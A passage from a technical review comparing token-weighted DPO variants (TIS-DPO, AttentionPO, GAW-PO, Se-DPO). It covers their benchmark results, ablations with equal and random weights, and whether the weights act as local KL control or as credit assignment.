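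GAW-PO changes only the rejected response, which may contain correct steps and good formatting as well as the mistake. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, compute the gradient that would make each rejected token more likely. They take its dot product with the gradient for the paired chosen response and with the average gradient for all chosen responses, and keep the larger value, s_t. A high value means that penalizing the token would also make good responses less likely. The weight is

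w_t = σ( −s_t / max|s| )

where the maximum is over the tokens of that rejected response. The ratio lies between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the token that conflicts most with the chosen responses loses about a quarter of its usual penalty.

| | TIS-DPO | AttentionPO | GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
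| Measure | Safe answers, Llama 2 | Length-controlled win rate, Llama 3 Instruct | Average of 11 benchmarks |
| DPO | 74.4% | 49.0% | 41.0% |
| Weighted method | 96.7% | 60.8% | 42.0% |
| Extra cost | About three times DPO's computation | Two forward passes per pair | 63 GPU-hours per dataset |

Calculating the weights for GAW-PO takes more GPU time than a single training run, which takes about 40 GPU-hours, but later runs can reuse the weights.

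The results are less consistent than they appear in the table. On the SFT version of Llama 3 8B, AttentionPO scored slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (21.6% against 22.9%) but well above it on Arena-Hard (49.7% against 38.5%). On the instruction-tuned version, AttentionPO scored above DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly below it on Arena-Hard. Training DPO for three epochs to match TIS-DPO's computation raised DPO's share of safe answers only to 79.8%. But when Dutulescu and colleagues tested TIS-DPO on mathematics, code and general knowledge, it beat DPO by just 0.3 points on average.

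GAW-PO's one-point lead over DPO comes from runs with different learning rates, 10 × 10^−6 for GAW-PO and 2 × 10^−6 for DPO. A sweep over β that used the higher rate for both showed a much larger difference. DPO did best at β = 0.02 and had lost almost all its performance by β = 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.8%. The sweep didn't test whether a lower learning rate would have kept DPO stable at small β.

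### Equal, random and borrowed weights

Such gains could come from the overall size of the weights rather than from which tokens get them. Dutulescu and colleagues tested this at β = 0.002 by giving every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, the average of their learned weights. In another run they drew the weights at random between 0 and 1.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (code) |
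|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | 39.9 | 68.8 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 |
| Equal | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 |

Weighting all tokens equally achieved about three-quarters of GAW-PO's improvement over the SFT model. More than half of GAW-PO's remaining lead comes from HumanEval+. A GAW-PO variant that compares each token with two group averages of chosen gradients instead of one overall average scored only 63.0% on that test, so the advantage there seems fragile.

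In the three-response example, DPO's loss can stay the same when the probabilities of both responses fall together. The equal weight may help because it makes the loss rise in that case. With the rejected response weighted by 0.489, the A policy has a loss of 0.465 and the C policy 0.559, instead of 0.313 for both. This works somewhat like a small amount of supervised training on the chosen response, and it requires no information about individual tokens.

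In TIS-DPO, setting every weight to 1 brought the share of safe answers back to 74.9%, close to the result for ordinary DPO. Random weights reduced it to 21%, but they are a poor comparison because some may have been negative, which trains the model in the wrong direction on those tokens. Liu and colleagues drew the random weights from between the two limits on the log ratio, so about a quarter were negative if the limits were the usual −0.5 and 1.5.

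Huang and colleagues used one model's attention to weight tokens when training another. With weights from the instruction-tuned Llama, the SFT version improved from 21.6% to 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2. With weights from the SFT version, the instruction-tuned model fell from 60.8% to 48.5%, about the same as DPO. This suggests that it matters which tokens get the weight. But Huang and colleagues took their DPO baselines from the SimPO paper and didn't train a model with equal weights at their own β of 0.005, so their training settings may account for part of the lead over DPO.

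### KL control or credit assignment

A weight on a token's log ratio can be read as a local β that controls KL, or as credit assignment, meaning how much of the preference to attribute to that token. *TLRS-DPO* (November 2026), a token-level method, describes β as the strength of "the KL regularization / preference scaling", which is consistent with both readings.

Even the papers that choose the first reading disagree about its direction. TIS-DPO and AttentionPO derive a local coefficient of w_tβ, so a heavily weighted token has a stricter penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that important tokens need more restraint because they dominate the reward and are the easiest to exploit. Se-DPO's local coefficient is β divided by the weight, so an important token has a looser penalty. Yet both methods multiply log ratios by their weights in the same way. The readings lead to different predictions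 about the next-token KL at a heavily weighted position:

| Reading | Predicted KL |
|---|---|
| Local coefficient w_tβ | Lower than at a lightly weighted position with the same rewards |
| Local coefficient β/w_t | Higher, but settling at a level set by the rewards and β_t |
| Credit assignment | Growing faster during training, with no limit of its own |

The gradients suggest that the weights assign credit to tokens. With the weights held fixed, each token's log-probability gradient is multiplied by β, its weight and a sigmoid factor shared by the whole pair, so a token's update doesn't shrink relative to the others just because that token has already moved far from the reference model. Huang and colleagues also found in their gradient analysis that tokens with larger weights get larger updates. TIS-DPO does include a KL term, but removing it lowered the share of safe answers only from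 96.7% to 95.3%.

A KL penalty also needs a single coefficient at each prefix, because it covers every possible next token. Both responses start from the same prompt, so their first tokens should share a coefficient, but GAW-PO gives the first chosen token a weight of 1 and the first rejected token at most 0.73. Dutulescu and colleagues accept that this makes the local-β reading inexact, and they describe their weights as credit assignment. On the local-β reading, the rejected tokens that GAW-PO is meant to protect would have the loosest penalty. TIS-DPO has a related problem, because its derivation assumes that a weight doesn't depend on which token appears at a position, but the formula for the weight uses that token's probabilities.

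Huang and colleagues admit that their weighted penalty has no exact solution, and instead bound the error of their approximation. The bound grows with the largest departure from equal weights. The distance it limits is at most 1, but with a weight 30 times the average and responses of about 350 tokens, the bound exceeds 1 unless every token's log ratio is below about 0.00002.

None of the four papers reports KL token by token. Liu and colleagues instead tracked weighted log ratios during training and found that they rose for chosen responses, whereas under DPO the ratios fell for both chosen and rejected responses. Zhao, Wang and Wu tracked credits and implicit rewards.

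A researcher could make the missing measurement fairly easily by calculating the next-token KL at every position in a set of held-out responses, grouping the positions by weight, and comparing the results with a run that used equal weights. The equal-weight run is especially important for Se-DPO because its credits depend on how far each token has already moved, so credit and KL would probably be correlated even if the credits had no effect. If heavily weighted positions had a lower KL than in the equal-weight run, that would support a local coefficient of w_tβ.

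A higher KL would fit both Se-DPO's explanation, a local penalty, and credit assignment. Longer training could help tell them apart. A local penalty should make the KL level off at each position, while credit assignment alone would let it grow until the pair's shared gradient faded.
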